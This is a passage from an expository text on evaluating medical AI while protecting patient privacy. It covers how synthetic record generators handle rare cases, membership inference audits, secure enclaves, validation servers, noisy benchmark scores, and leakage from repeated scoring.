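An evaluator who wants to extend Folktables to the 2025 survey should first find out how the Bureau protected the new records. If the Bureau replaces swapping and partly synthetic values with coarser categories, a model's score could change between the 2024 and 2025 files even if neither the model nor the population did. To separate the effect of the new protection from real change, the evaluator could reduce the 2024 records to the same categories and score the model on them again, although this would not undo the swaps in the 2024 file.

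## Synthetic records and how well they reproduce small groups

The last step of TopDown writes one artificial record for each person in its adjusted counts, so the 2020 Census tables come from synthetic data. A hospital could similarly replace its patient records with artificial ones. It could then release individual records, which noisy tables don't provide, and no row would belong to a real person. Generators reproduce common patterns fairly well, but they do poorly on the unusual patients that a test of rare cases needs.

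### From real records to artificial ones

Most generators fit a statistical model to real records and then draw new records from the model at random. Suppose the hospital fits a very simple model to its 200,000 admissions, which include 200 patients with the rare condition. Ten of those patients are under 30, and six arrived without the usual fever. Two are in both groups.

1. The hospital calculates that one patient in 1,000 has the condition. Among those patients, 5% are under 30 and 3% have no fever.
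2. For each artificial patient, a computer uses these shares to draw at random whether the patient has the condition, is under 30 and has a fever.
3. After 200,000 draws, the file contains about 200 patients with the condition, about 10 of them under 30 and about 6 without a fever. All three totals match the real records.

The real records also contain two young patients without a fever. Synthetic files would contain 0.3 such patients on average (200 × 5% × 3%), because the model treats age and fever as unrelated. About three in four files would contain none. A system that relies on fever to recognise the condition would miss these patients, and a test on the synthetic file would probably not reveal the problem.

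The hospital could let fever depend on age as well as on the condition. The model would then estimate that 20% of young patients with the condition have no fever, and the file would contain two of them on average. But that 20% comes from ten people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Drawing more artificial patients does not narrow the range. A file with 1,000 young patients with the condition would include about 200 without a fever, all based on the same two real people.

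The hospital can't keep adding details in this way, because twelve yes-or-no details make 4,096 combinations, far more than 200 patients could fill. Designers therefore limit how many details a model can connect. PrivBayes, a popular generator, arranges a table's columns in a network where each column depends directly on only a few others. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) tested it with a limit of three direct dependencies per column for most datasets. If one patient had an unusual combination of six details, such a model would learn only overlapping parts of it. It would then spread those parts across many artificial patients, few or none of whom would have all six.

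Other generators use neural networks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network writes records while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A GAN can in principle learn any combination. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) explain in *Position* that, in practice, training rewards generators for getting common records right and gives them little support where records are few. A large network can also memorise a patient's record. If a combination occurred only once, a generator can blur the case, which makes it useless for the test, or reproduce it, which may expose the patient.

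Unique combinations of attributes are common in medical data. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, used 604 hospital discharge summaries labelled for obesity and related conditions, with 16 labels in all. The summaries contained 429 different combinations of labels, 354 of which occurred only once, so diagnoses alone distinguished 59% of the summaries from every other in the collection.

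### Fitted models, private models and simulators

| Kind of generator | Where its patterns come from | What happens to rare cases | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to real records | The hospital's patients | The model blurs or copies them | No mathematical limit |
| Model fitted under differential privacy | The hospital's patients, with noise added during fitting | They appear only if enough patients share them | Limit set by ε |
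| Simulator written from medical knowledge | Guidelines and published statistics | They appear only if the authors wrote them in | Little risk, because no patient's record goes in |

Under differential privacy at ε = 1, "enough" patients means about 14, as calculated earlier.

The best-known simulator is Synthea, an open-source program from the MITRE Corporation. It simulates people's lives from birth to death using flow charts of diseases and treatments, which are based on clinical guidelines and public statistics. In 2019 Junqiao Chen and colleagues compared its patients with published measures of healthcare quality. Synthea did fairly well on demographics and the services patients received, but poorly on outcomes, including complications after hip or knee replacement. Its patients have complications at realistic rates only if someone has written those complications into the program with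 realistic odds.

Simulators have become less common in research. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (Nafis, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 134 studies of synthetic health data and found that about 78% used models fitted to data.

### Good averages, wrong subgroups

In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested four generators on PRIME-CVD, a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults built from Australian health statistics. About 4% of its members have a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. The designers specified how each variable affects the others, so researchers can check whether a generator preserves those relationships.

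All four generators reproduced the overall distributions of variables such as age, blood pressure and smoking. Two of them made body mass index and blood pressure less varied than in the original data, with too few extreme values. Errors also grew when Kuo and colleagues divided the cohort into five groups by neighbourhood disadvantage.

Kuo and colleagues then fitted a standard risk model to each synthetic dataset and used it to predict events in the original cohort. Ideally, when predicted risk rises by 10 points, the share of people who have an event also rises by 10 points. They measured how far the slope of this relationship was from 1. A deviation of 0.35 means the share rises by 6.5 or 13.5 points instead.

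For the whole cohort, the best generator had a deviation of 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 of a risk model fitted to the original data. Within the five groups, its deviation was 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original data. The other three generators did worse in 13 of 15 comparisons, with deviations of up to 0.99. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would have concluded that the synthetic data were as good as the original.

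Each of these groups contained between 8,000 and 12,000 people. Kuo and colleagues did not test small groups, such as one of 200 people, which would probably be reproduced less accurately. Hospital records are also messier than a simulated cohort, but we can't tell from one cohort how much this matters.

The results were better for the relative effect of each risk factor, such as how much smoking multiplies the risk. Three of the four generators gave estimates broadly in line with the original data. But when Kuo and colleagues used an algorithm to find which variables were directly related, typically more than half of the links it found in the synthetic data were absent from the original data.

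### Impossible patients in a cancer registry

*Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, compares seven generators on four datasets. Only one dataset was medical, with a million cases from the German cancer registries. The researchers tuned six of the generators separately to each dataset and effectively switched off privacy noise in the ones that offered it. The results therefore show roughly what these generators can do without privacy constraints.

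They checked how closely the synthetic data matched the real frequency of every pair of values, such as "male" with "lung cancer", and how many of the real pairs appeared at all. They also looked for contradictions. Each case has a full diagnosis code and a shorter code for the broader category, and the full code must begin with the shorter one.

| Generator | Average error in pair frequencies | Real pairs that appear | Records with contradictory codes |
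|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSyn | below 0.0001 | 94% | 0.08% |
| TabDDPM | 0.0006 | 94% | 1.07% |
| TVAE | 0.0015 | 92% | 21.13% |
| PGM | 0.0020 | 97% | 93.48% |
| TableDiffusion | 0.0028 | 45% | 24.93% |
| CTGAN | 0.0031 | 98% | 46.41% |
| GReaT | 0.0073 | 73% | 0% |

The simplest check compares how often each value occurs, which reveals little about whether the values within a record are consistent. PGM reproduced these frequencies almost exactly, yet 93% of its records contained contradictions. In 8% of them, the patient had a cancer that does not occur in that sex, such as prostate cancer in a woman.

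PrivSyn was the best generator overall, but it still left out 6% of the real pairs. Because it matched the frequencies so closely, the missing pairs must be rare. Some of this loss is unavoidable when records are drawn at random. If a pair occurs once in a million real cases, a generator that uses its exact frequency will still leave it out of 37% of synthetic files with a million records. A test designer who needs a particular case therefore has to specify it when generating the records.

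GReaT, a language model trained on rows of the table, produced no contradictions but missed 27% of the real pairs. This may be partly because the team used only 10,000 records with it to save computing time.

Escudié and colleagues warn that deleting impossible records can make some groups too small if the errors are concentrated in them. The rule for identifying impossible records can also delete possible ones. If the original data include no men with breast cancer, a rule that deletes every pair of values absent from those data will remove any synthetic men who have it, although the disease does occur in men.

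#### Choosing a measure of quality

The ranking of the generators depends on the measure. GReaT ranks last on pair frequencies but produces contradictory records least often. PGM misses few real pairs but produces contradictory records most often. Escudié and colleagues also tried two other common measures of statistical distance, and the same four generators ranked highest. Similar measures can therefore agree and still fail to detect impossible patients.

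Nafis and colleagues found that researchers have no consensus on which measures to use and often apply the same measure inconsistently. Of the 134 studies, 79% included charts for readers to judge by eye, but only nine (about 7%) asked experts such as doctors to review the records. This is a serious gap for rare cases, because a doctor can notice that a synthetic patient makes no medical sense even when every column looks normal on its own. A hospital with 200 synthetic patients with a rare condition could reasonably ask its doctors to read all of their records.

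### Small groups that grow or vanish

Differential privacy adds another distortion, which can make a small group too large or too small. Ganev and colleagues used PrivBayes and two GANs to generate 100 synthetic datasets for each setting, with privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to 100 and without differential privacy. One of the original datasets covered 49,983 stays in Texas hospitals, of which 19.5% lasted a week or longer.

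As privacy became stronger, PrivBayes made the long stays more common than they really were, which Ganev and colleagues call a Robin Hood effect because the small group gains from the large one. PATE-GAN usually made the long stays rarer, which the researchers call a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much being given more. The other GAN, DP-WGAN, kept the groups at about the right size as long as ε was above 0.1, but did less well on a dataset with 20 groups of shoppers.

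PrivBayes inflates small groups for the same reason as TopDown, since it also replaces negative noisy counts with zero and rescales the rest.

PATE-GAN divides the real records among many judges, each of which learns to tell real records from artificial ones. The judges then vote on each record the generator produces, with noise added to the vote. Suppose the hospital divided its 20,000 admissions among 100 judges. The 20 patients with the rare condition could reach at most 20 judges, so at least 80 would have no examples of the condition and would be unlikely to accept a record that includes it. The generator would learn to stop producing such records. This matches the explanation that Ganev and colleagues suggest for the results.

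In one experiment, nine-tenths of the eights were removed from a standard collection of handwritten digits. PATE-GAN then produced no eights at all, even without privacy noise.

A hospital can correct the size of a group by asking the generator for a fixed number of patients with the condition, but this does not correct the patients' other characteristics. When Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic hospital stays, precision fell more for the smaller group as privacy became stronger, whether the generator had made that group too large or too small. If PrivBayes turns 20 patients with the condition into 60, the extra 40 come from noise and give the hospital no more evidence about the condition.

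### Whether the artificial records protect the real patients

A synthetic file can reveal that a particular person's record was used to generate it, even if no row copies a real record. Working this out is called membership inference. If the hospital fitted a generator only to its 200 patients with the rare condition, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was used would know the neighbour's diagnosis.

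The attacker compares the synthetic file with what it would probably look like without the target. Suppose a condition almost never occurs in teenagers, but the synthetic file contains three 19-year-old women from the same district who have it. A real patient like them was probably in the original data, and her presence changed the synthetic file noticeably because so few others were like her.

In 2022, Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso tested synthetic tables and found that the tables did not reliably protect the people whose records stood out most. They also found that nobody could predict which patterns a generator would keep or lose, so a hospital could not know in advance who would be protected. Coarsening is easier to check because the hospital can see which details it has removed.

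Zhao and colleagues argue that many people treat synthetic data as private because the records are artificial. They screened papers from three leading AI conferences in 2024 and 2025, and at one of the 2025 conferences, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a test attack. Companies that sell synthetic data often check only for exact copies of real records. Zhao and colleagues want anyone who claims privacy to say what kind of attacker they assume, state which risks the claim covers and provide evidence. Even a formal guarantee can fail if the software implements it incorrectly. Ganev and colleagues found and fixed an error in the open-source version of PrivBayes that broke its guarantee.

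Kuo and colleagues argue that today's synthetic medical records are too unrealistic for privacy to be the main concern. This may be true of the typical record, but a generator can represent most patients inaccurately and still memorise a few. The results of Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso are evidence against relying on poor quality to protect privacy.

#### An audit of synthetic text

Sun and colleagues measured the privacy risk of synthetic text, including text based on the 604 discharge summaries. They trained a small language model on real documents, had it write new ones, and then ran an attack to identify the training documents from the new ones. They also tested two methods that don't retrain the model. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a document the model was given above one it wasn't, so random guessing scores 50%.

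Without differential privacy, the model leaked a lot of information about its training documents. On three of the four collections, the best attack on the most unusual documents scored between 79% and 83%. It identified 34% to 61% of the documents used in training while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others.

Ordinary records were also exposed. On the discharge summaries, an attacker with a sample of similar notes scored 66% for randomly chosen patients, 69% for patients with at least eight of the labelled conditions, and 60% for the most unusual notes overall. The extra risk for outliers was clearest in a test on European Union legal documents, in which Sun and colleagues attacked unusual and randomly chosen documents together. At the same false alarm rate, the attack identified 50% of the unusual documents and 12% of the random ones. The researchers ran only two such direct comparisons,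 without and with privacy noise, one on each of two collections, so it is unclear how far the gap would carry over to hospital notes.

Differential privacy, at budgets from ε = 0.5 to 4, reduced the attack's average score against the trained model from 80% to 59%. Sun and colleagues interpret the 59% as a remaining leak, but the leak is probably smaller than that score suggests. Each score comes from the best of 32 similarity measures, chosen after the answers were known, and the best of 32 guesses will usually beat 50% by luck. When they combined the measures without using the answers, the attack typically scored between 44% and 57% under differential privacy, which is close to guessing.

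Sun and colleagues also report that about 40% of the remaining leak comes from a tenth of the records. This does not show that a few patients carry most of the risk. If the scores of individual records were pure chance and followed a bell curve, the top tenth would still account for about 44% of the total, counting only positive scores. The records in the top tenth also changed from one release to the next. None of five features, including length and unusualness, reliably predicted which records leaked, though with groups of 16 to 71 records, the study could have missed all but strong relationships. Sun and colleagues call the concentration only suggestive.

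A hospital therefore can't pick out the vulnerable patients in advance and protect only them. It has to repeat the test attack on each synthetic release.

### Extra protection for unusual patients

To reduce the influence of unusual records on a generator, Asiaee and colleagues use a tenth of the privacy budget to make a noisy estimate of how unusual each record is. They then give the most unusual records less weight when they fit the model. A patient's privacy loss in the fitting step is proportional to the weight of their record.

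When the generator gives some patients less weight, the test set loses information about them in the same proportion. If each of 20 patients with a rare condition has half the usual weight, together they influence the generator about as much as 10 patients would. The condition becomes rarer in the synthetic records, and its symptoms become harder to distinguish from noise.

Asiaee and colleagues tried this on 6,000 simulated records, including 120 outliers they had added. They measured the attacker's advantage (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect attack) on the most unusual tenth of the records. They also trained a classifier on the synthetic data and scored it on real data (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score). The results below are for ε = 4.

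| Method | Attacker's advantage, most unusual tenth | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.841 | 0.772 |
| Ordinary differential privacy | 0.760 | 0.734 |
| Less weight for unusual records | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| Unusual records removed | 0.720 | 0.690 |

Reducing the weight of the records gave almost as much protection as removing them, with a smaller loss of accuracy. But the gain over ordinary differential privacy was small, and the attacker's advantage remained high. On two standard datasets, one of census incomes and one of credit applications, the method brought no consistent improvement.

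The advantage figures are also hard to interpret, because the same attack was barely better than guessing on the full set of records, with an advantage of about 0.01. The attack may partly measure how unusual a record is, rather than whether the generator used it.

The classifier's score is an average over all test records, so it does not show what happened to the outliers. Asiaee and colleagues warn that the method may represent minority groups less faithfully, and suggest treating the amount of extra protection as a policy choice.

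### Uses that the evidence supports

Many people who work with synthetic data use it to write and debug software while they wait for access to the real records, and would reply that they never meant it to replace real patients. Zhao and colleagues accept this use as long as nobody presents it as proof of privacy. The Census Bureau's 2026 rules still allow this use.

There is good evidence for using synthetic records to test software. Testing a program that reads hospital charts requires records in the right format, with plausible gaps and a wide range of values, but it does not matter whether 1% or 3% of the patients have a complication. Synthea is a good choice because developers can use it without any patient data. Models fitted to real records can also work, but some need checking first. For example, software that rejects invalid codes would reject most of the cancer cases PGM generates.

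The case for using synthetic records to study common patterns is more limited. PrivSyn almost exactly reproduced how often pairs of values occur in a million cancer cases, though without meaningful privacy noise. Most of Kuo and colleagues' generators preserved the relative effects of risk factors, but estimates of a patient's actual risk were unreliable even in groups of 8,000 or more. Researchers could use synthetic records to choose which questions to study, but would need the real records to answer them.

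Synthetic patients with rare conditions are more useful for finding a system's failures than for estimating how often they occur. For example, a doctor could write a record for a 19-year-old who has a rare condition but no fever. If the system misses this patient and the case is medically possible, the hospital has found a real weakness. But if the system detects 95 of 100 patients written this way, the hospital still does not know what share of real patients it would detect, because the doctor chose which difficulties to include.

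## Keeping the records in place and releasing only scores

A patient case invented by a doctor can expose a weakness in a hospital's system, but the hospital needs real patients' records to measure how often the system fails. It can use those records unaltered if it runs the system where they are stored and releases only the results. Institutions do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who may read the records.

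| Arrangement | Who can read the records | What leaves the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed download | Approved researchers, on their own computers | A de-identified copy |
| Secure enclave | Approved researchers, inside a controlled environment | Results that staff have checked |
| Test inside one hospital | The hospital's own staff and partners | Scores |
| Validation server | Nobody outside the institution | Results of programs that outsiders wrote on synthetic data |

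### Credentialed download

Credentialed download is the most open arrangement, because an altered copy of the records leaves the hospital. To get MIMIC-IV from the PhysioNet website, a researcher must take a course in human subjects research, become a credentialed PhysioNet user, and sign a data use agreement, according to the MIMIC documentation. Under the agreement, users may work with the data only for lawful scientific research and must share their code if they publish their results openly. Their obligations continue after the agreement ends.

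Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' computers, so testing one on patient records means sending the records to its developer. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits users from sharing the data with third parties, including through the online interfaces that developers sell. It also forbids outside language-model services to keep any of the data, and strongly recommends models that researchers run themselves.

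Researchers have used hosted models whose providers promise not to keep the data. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns 3,509 MIMIC-IV admissions into a test in which a model acts as the attending physician. At each stage, the model must question four simulated sources, such as a nurse and a laboratory, before it chooses drugs, procedures and diagnoses. The team used OpenAI's models under a zero-retention policy and ran four older open models for comparison. GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 0.31 out of 1 for agreement with what the hospital's doctors did.

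Lu and colleagues point out that a reasonable alternative treatment can count as a miss. Only someone with access to the cases can tell how many misses are of this kind, and PhysioNet limits that access to credentialed users.

Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built another test, *ClinTraceBench*, from MIMIC-IV. They had a language model turn the records of 385 patients into conversations between patient and doctor, and wrote 6,271 questions about them. They published the questions, the correct answers and 200,672 model predictions, but withheld the conversations because MIMIC-IV's terms forbid passing them on. Outsiders can therefore recheck the scoring but can't test a new model without PhysioNet's approval. The public part still contains patient data, because the answers to 1,500 of the questions are real, though de-identified, laboratory values from particular dates.

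Both tests, like the physician-assistant test by Du and colleagues, use data from the same Boston hospital. Good results on all three don't show that a model works anywhere else.

### Secure enclaves

US statistical agencies keep their most detailed files in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of more than 30 secure offices, mostly at universities. Once a project is approved, the researcher takes the same oath of confidentiality as census staff and analyses the data there. Staff check every result before it leaves. The researcher works with confidential files instead of the protected public versions, but the process costs money and often takes many months.

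The check on results can itself block findings about rare cases. The hospital's system detected 15 of the 20 patients with the rare condition and missed five. If an enclave applied the Medicare rule, which withholds any count below 11, staff would have to withhold the five. They would also have to withhold the 15, because a reader who knew the total could subtract it to find the other count. The records would be intact, but the enclave could not release the one result the hospital wanted. With 200 patients, 150 detected and 50 missed, it could release both counts.

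A national enclave is more likely to have enough patients. OpenSAFELY, which University of Oxford researchers and their partners set up in 2020 to study COVID-19, works inside the data centres of the two companies that hold most English family doctors' records. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the platform runs them on the real records, and trained staff check the resulting tables. The researchers never see an individual record, and the platform publishes a log of every program it runs. OpenSAFELY covers more than 55 million people, so it would include about 550 patients with a condition that affects one person in 100,000.

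The platform's designers built it for statistical programs, and it holds coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, but not doctors' free text. It could therefore test an AI model that predicts risk from a patient's codes, but not one that reads hospital charts.

### Tests inside one hospital

Stanford researchers instead made a test they can renew. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* describes its first version, which has 508 questions drawn from 63,878 notes about 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. The model must search a patient's earlier notes for facts a doctor would need on admission. Nine models answered the questions through secure deployments approved for patient data. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, found 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and three open models found about 74%. A hospital can therefore learn a good deal without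 sending records to any outside company.

The team included only patients with at least 100 earlier notes. This suits a test of searching long records, but it excludes patients who arrive with a rare condition and little history.

In 2026 the team ran its question generator again on 100 newly admitted patients and got 1,000 new questions. One open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, found 73% of the facts in the original test and 70% in the new one, so the new questions were no easier. No physician reviewed them. Physicians had judged 83.7% of the first batch clinically relevant before filtering, so if the new batch is similar, about 160 of its questions are not clinically relevant.

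Fresh questions matter because a model may have seen old ones during training, even inside a hospital. Stanford also uses this collection of notes to develop AI models, so the team drew its original patients from a part reserved for testing.

The Stanford team also showed why outsiders need to read the questions. It looked for other reasonable interpretations of 100 questions, and physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of them. When the team scored each response against the accepted answer that suited it best, the share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points on average, and one system moved from tenth place to fourth. Always choosing the most favourable answer overstates every system's performance, so the true correction is probably smaller. But the ranking still depends on decisions about individual questions, which outsiders can't challenge if they see only the scores.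 The team plans to share the de-identified notes, questions and answers with researchers who sign an agreement and complete ethics training.

A hospital with few cases of a rare condition could ask others to run the same test. If five hospitals each have 200 patients with the condition, each can run the system on its own records and send back only the number of patients tested and the number detected. The total might be 750 detected of 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 78%, and no record would leave its hospital. The doctors at all five would have to agree on what counts as the condition and as a detection. They would also have to explain any odd result without seeing each other's records.

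### Validation servers

A validation server lets outsiders develop a program on synthetic records and then has staff run it on the real ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the best-known example, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which links people's answers to a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, to their tax and benefit records. Under an earlier protocol, users could take synthetic results away without review, but the Bureau validated a program only if the user had first run it on the Bureau's own server. A new process began in July 2024. The Bureau reads the 2026 order as barring synthetic data in new products, but not in those already published. The rules its review board issued in July 2026 still let researchers write programs on synthetic records that staff then run on the real ones.

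Researchers can measure the synthetic file's errors by running the same analyses on it and on the confidential file. In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, Stanley and Totty (2025) did this for many analyses. The median difference between the two sets of results was 8% for descriptive statistics and 24% for regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others. The conclusions were often similar, but at the median difference, a regression estimate of 10 in the confidential data would be 7.6 or 12.4 in the synthetic data. Medians were more accurate than means or measures of spread, which depend more on extreme values.

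Validation returns the real result, which may reveal something about a person. A verification server reports only whether a finding from the synthetic data also holds in the real data. Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification*, built one for data on the careers of US federal employees.

1. The server splits the real employees at random into many groups.
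2. It counts the groups in which the finding holds, for example that one group of workers earns at least a certain percentage less than another.
3. It adds Laplace noise to that count and releases it. Each employee is in only one group, so a little noise is enough for differential privacy.

The team used the system to study pay differences between races. Some differences in the synthetic data held up and others did not, which a user with only the synthetic file could not have known.

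This works because the government employs millions of people. Splitting the hospital's 20 patients with the rare condition into ten groups would leave two in each, far too few to show whether a system detects more than 70% of such cases. The useful part of the idea for a hospital is the division of labour, in which a company could get its software working on synthetic charts in the right format and the hospital could then run the finished system on the real charts.

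### Whether the public part is the easy part

Some test makers publish part of a test and restrict the rest. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,500 Chinese medical cases that physicians wrote or adapted from de-identified real cases. Each case comes with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Anyone can download the 900 cases labelled low difficulty, with the criteria but without the reference answers. Researchers who want all 2,500 must request them and agree to non-commercial use.

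An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets no credit on the main score, and credit rises after that. The team chose 10 because physicians who answered a sample of the cases met about 10 on average.

| Difficulty | Cases | Access | Average score of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | Public | 28.5% |
| Medium | 800 | On request | 24.8% |
| High | 800 | On request | 18.0% |

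The average over all 2,500 cases is about 24%, so a developer with only the public cases would see scores more than four points too high. The average on the hardest cases is more than ten points below the public average, and every model did worse on them. The easy cases also contain more patient education and summarising, while the hard ones contain more medication instructions and personalised treatment plans. A developer who practises on the public cases is therefore largely practising different tasks from those in the hard ones.

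One test can't establish a general rule, and its makers divided the cases by difficulty, not by how recognisable the patients were. There is still reason to expect the same pattern when a hospital withholds cases to protect privacy, because the most recognisable patients may also be the hardest to diagnose. The gap will vary between systems, as it did for systems A and B when the hospital withheld eight of its 20 rare cases. Zheng and colleagues published scores for each level, which lets readers see the gap. A hospital that splits its test set should do the same and, if it can, draw the public part at random from every level.

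### Adding noise to a score

A score is a count, so a hospital can protect it by adding Laplace noise, as it would for any other count. In the example of 15 detections among 20 patients, ε is 1 and the total of 20 is assumed to be already public.

1. Chance in which patients happened to arrive gives the count a standard deviation (a typical error) of √(20 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 1.9 cases.
2. Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.4 cases.
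3. The two are independent, so their squares add. The total is √(3.75 + 2), or 2.4 cases.

Measured as a share of 20 patients, the typical error rises from about 10 percentage points to 12, a modest increase in return for a formal privacy guarantee.

The noise grows quickly if the hospital scores more systems. Ten systems tested on the same patients must share the privacy budget, so each gets ε = 0.1 and the noise in its count rises to 14 cases. About three in ten of the published counts would then exceed 20, the number of patients. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, assuming a true detection rate of 75%.

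| Patients with the condition | No noise | One system, ε = 1 | Ten systems sharing ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 71 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With 200 patients, noise barely affects a single released score, and if ten are released, they are poor but usable. Pooling reduces both the chance error and the relative size of the noise.

A hospital that only wants to choose a system can use less of its privacy budget by adding noise to every system's count, keeping the counts secret and announcing only which system has the highest noisy count. Dwork and Roth's textbook shows that this uses one ε however many systems are compared. The hospital may still pick the wrong system. If system A detects 15 of the 20 patients and system B detects 17, noise at ε = 1 alone would put A ahead about 14% of the time.

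### What repeated scoring gives away

A dishonest company could use exact scores to learn what is in the records. It submits a fake system that diagnoses the rare condition in every 19-year-old woman and no one else. If the hospital reports one correct detection, the company knows that the test set includes exactly one 19-year-old woman with the condition. It then submits a second version that also requires a mention of drug dependency in the chart. The new score, one or zero, reveals whether her chart mentions it.

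Noise makes each score less exact, but averaging repeated scores removes most of it. If the company submitted the same fake system 100 times and got fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the average would be accurate to about 0.14 cases. The hospital therefore has to count every submission against one privacy budget and stop releasing scores when the budget runs out. It can also return the same noisy score whenever a submission is repeated, and inspect the code, though a hidden rule inside a large neural network would be very hard to find.

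Scores can also leak information about the test set when companies are honest. A developer who tests ten versions of a system and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. If every version has a true detection rate of 75% and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will detect nearly 18 of the 20 patients on average, or 89%. Real versions of one system make similar mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. Adding noise to the scores helps here too. Dwork and others showed in 2015 that differentially private answers limit how closely anyone can tune a system to a hidden test. With only 20 patients, though, the privacy budget would run out after one or two scores. The hospital would do better to accept one final version from each company, or to renew its cases as Stanford does.

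### Rare cases from published reports

Doctors already publish case reports on unusual patients, and journals usually require the patient's consent. Test makers can use these reports without access to confidential records.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns reports published in the first half of 2025 into 1,407 cases with 6,605 multiple-choice questions, which follow each patient from first symptoms to long-term care. The team checked the questions with 239 physicians and plans to update the test twice a year. The best of 26 models handled 35.7% of the cases correctly, though stronger models have appeared since. Senior doctors did better than most of the models tested.

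The updates are there because anything public can end up in a model's training data. In a trial run, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points less on cases published after its training data ended. The drop may be partly because the newer cases required medical knowledge the model lacked, and partly because it had already seen answers to older cases.

LiveClin sorted reports into 72 disease groups and aimed for 20 cases from each, so that common diseases would not dominate. This gives rare diseases far more weight than they have in any hospital. Each group also has as few cases as the hospital has for its rare condition, so a group's score is as uncertain as the hospital's score for that condition.

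In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for patients whom standard guidelines don't cover. They started with 53,617 reports and kept the recent ones that few other articles had cited, assuming that a problem nobody has followed up is still rare. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote a question about the main novelty in each of 1,500 reports, and another model changed details such as age and ethnicity so that the case would differ from the published one. Physicians accepted 639 of the questions. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without help, and up to 82% when it could consult retrieved articles. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, though physicians agreed with its grades in 93 of 100 checks.

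Each step of this process shapes what the test measures. Internal medicine and surgery supply 71% of the questions. The team excluded reports in which doctors had applied a standard procedure to a rare disease, because the answers would be trivial. Those patients matter as much as any others to a hospital, since the system must recognise the disease before anyone can apply the standard treatment. Changing a patient's age could also remove what made the case unusual, such as a 19-year-old having a disease of old age. Three physicians reviewed an early version and judged the changes medically coherent.

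Case reports are already a selected sample before anyone builds a test from them. Doctors write up cases that surprised them, and only those in which someone eventually recognised the illness. The reports therefore leave out patients whose rare disease was never found, the people a detection system is meant to help. The cases are more unusual than a hospital's typical patients, but the descriptions are tidier than real charts, so a system's score could be too low or too high.

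Such a score can't give a hospital's miss rate, because the reports don't include the number of similar patients who went unreported. The reports are more useful as examples of specific difficulties that really occurred. If a model fails on a patient from a published report who had the rare condition without a fever, the hospital can search its own 200 records for patients who also had it without a fever and count how many the model misses, without releasing any records.

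## Checking whether a protected test set gives the same scores as the real records

A hospital can score any system on its own 200 patients with the rare condition. A developer who has only the hospital's protected test set has to trust that a system scoring 85% there would score about 85% on the real charts. Only the hospital holds both sets, so it has to check this before it publishes the protected one.

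### Teaching a model and grading one

Researchers who make synthetic data often check it with a method called "train on synthetic, test on real". They train one model on the synthetic records and another on real ones, then test both on real records that neither has seen. If the two models score about the same, the synthetic records worked about as well as real ones for training.

Training a model on synthetic records and testing it on real ones does not show whether the synthetic records would work as a test set. A model trained on the hospital's 20 textbook-like synthetic patients might detect 15 of the 20 real ones, as many as a model trained on real charts, so the synthetic data would pass this check. But the model trained on synthetic patients might score 19 or 20 out of 20 when tested on those same patients.

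The result also depends on the kind of model researchers train. Jordon and colleagues point out in a later essay that a simple statistical model may learn equally well from real and synthetic data while a more complex one does much worse with the synthetic data, and that averaging the two models' results would hide the problem.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, evaluated synthetic intensive care records separately as training data and as test data. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Models trained on records from one generator, TimeDiff, scored 0.003 away from models trained on real records. But when a model trained on real records was tested on TimeDiff's records, its score was 0.019 away from its score on real patients. Ibrahim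 and colleagues suggest that generators smooth out unusual patterns. A model can adapt to smoothed data during training but not afterward. When they redesigned another generator to produce test data, its gap fell to between 0.003 and 0.014.

### Whether the order of systems survives

Many people who use a test only want to know which system is best. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, proposed a measure for this, which they call synthetic ranking agreement. They train and test several algorithms on the real data, then train and test the same algorithms on the synthetic data. If R is an algorithm's real score and S its synthetic score, algorithms i and j are in the same order on both when

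(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) > 0

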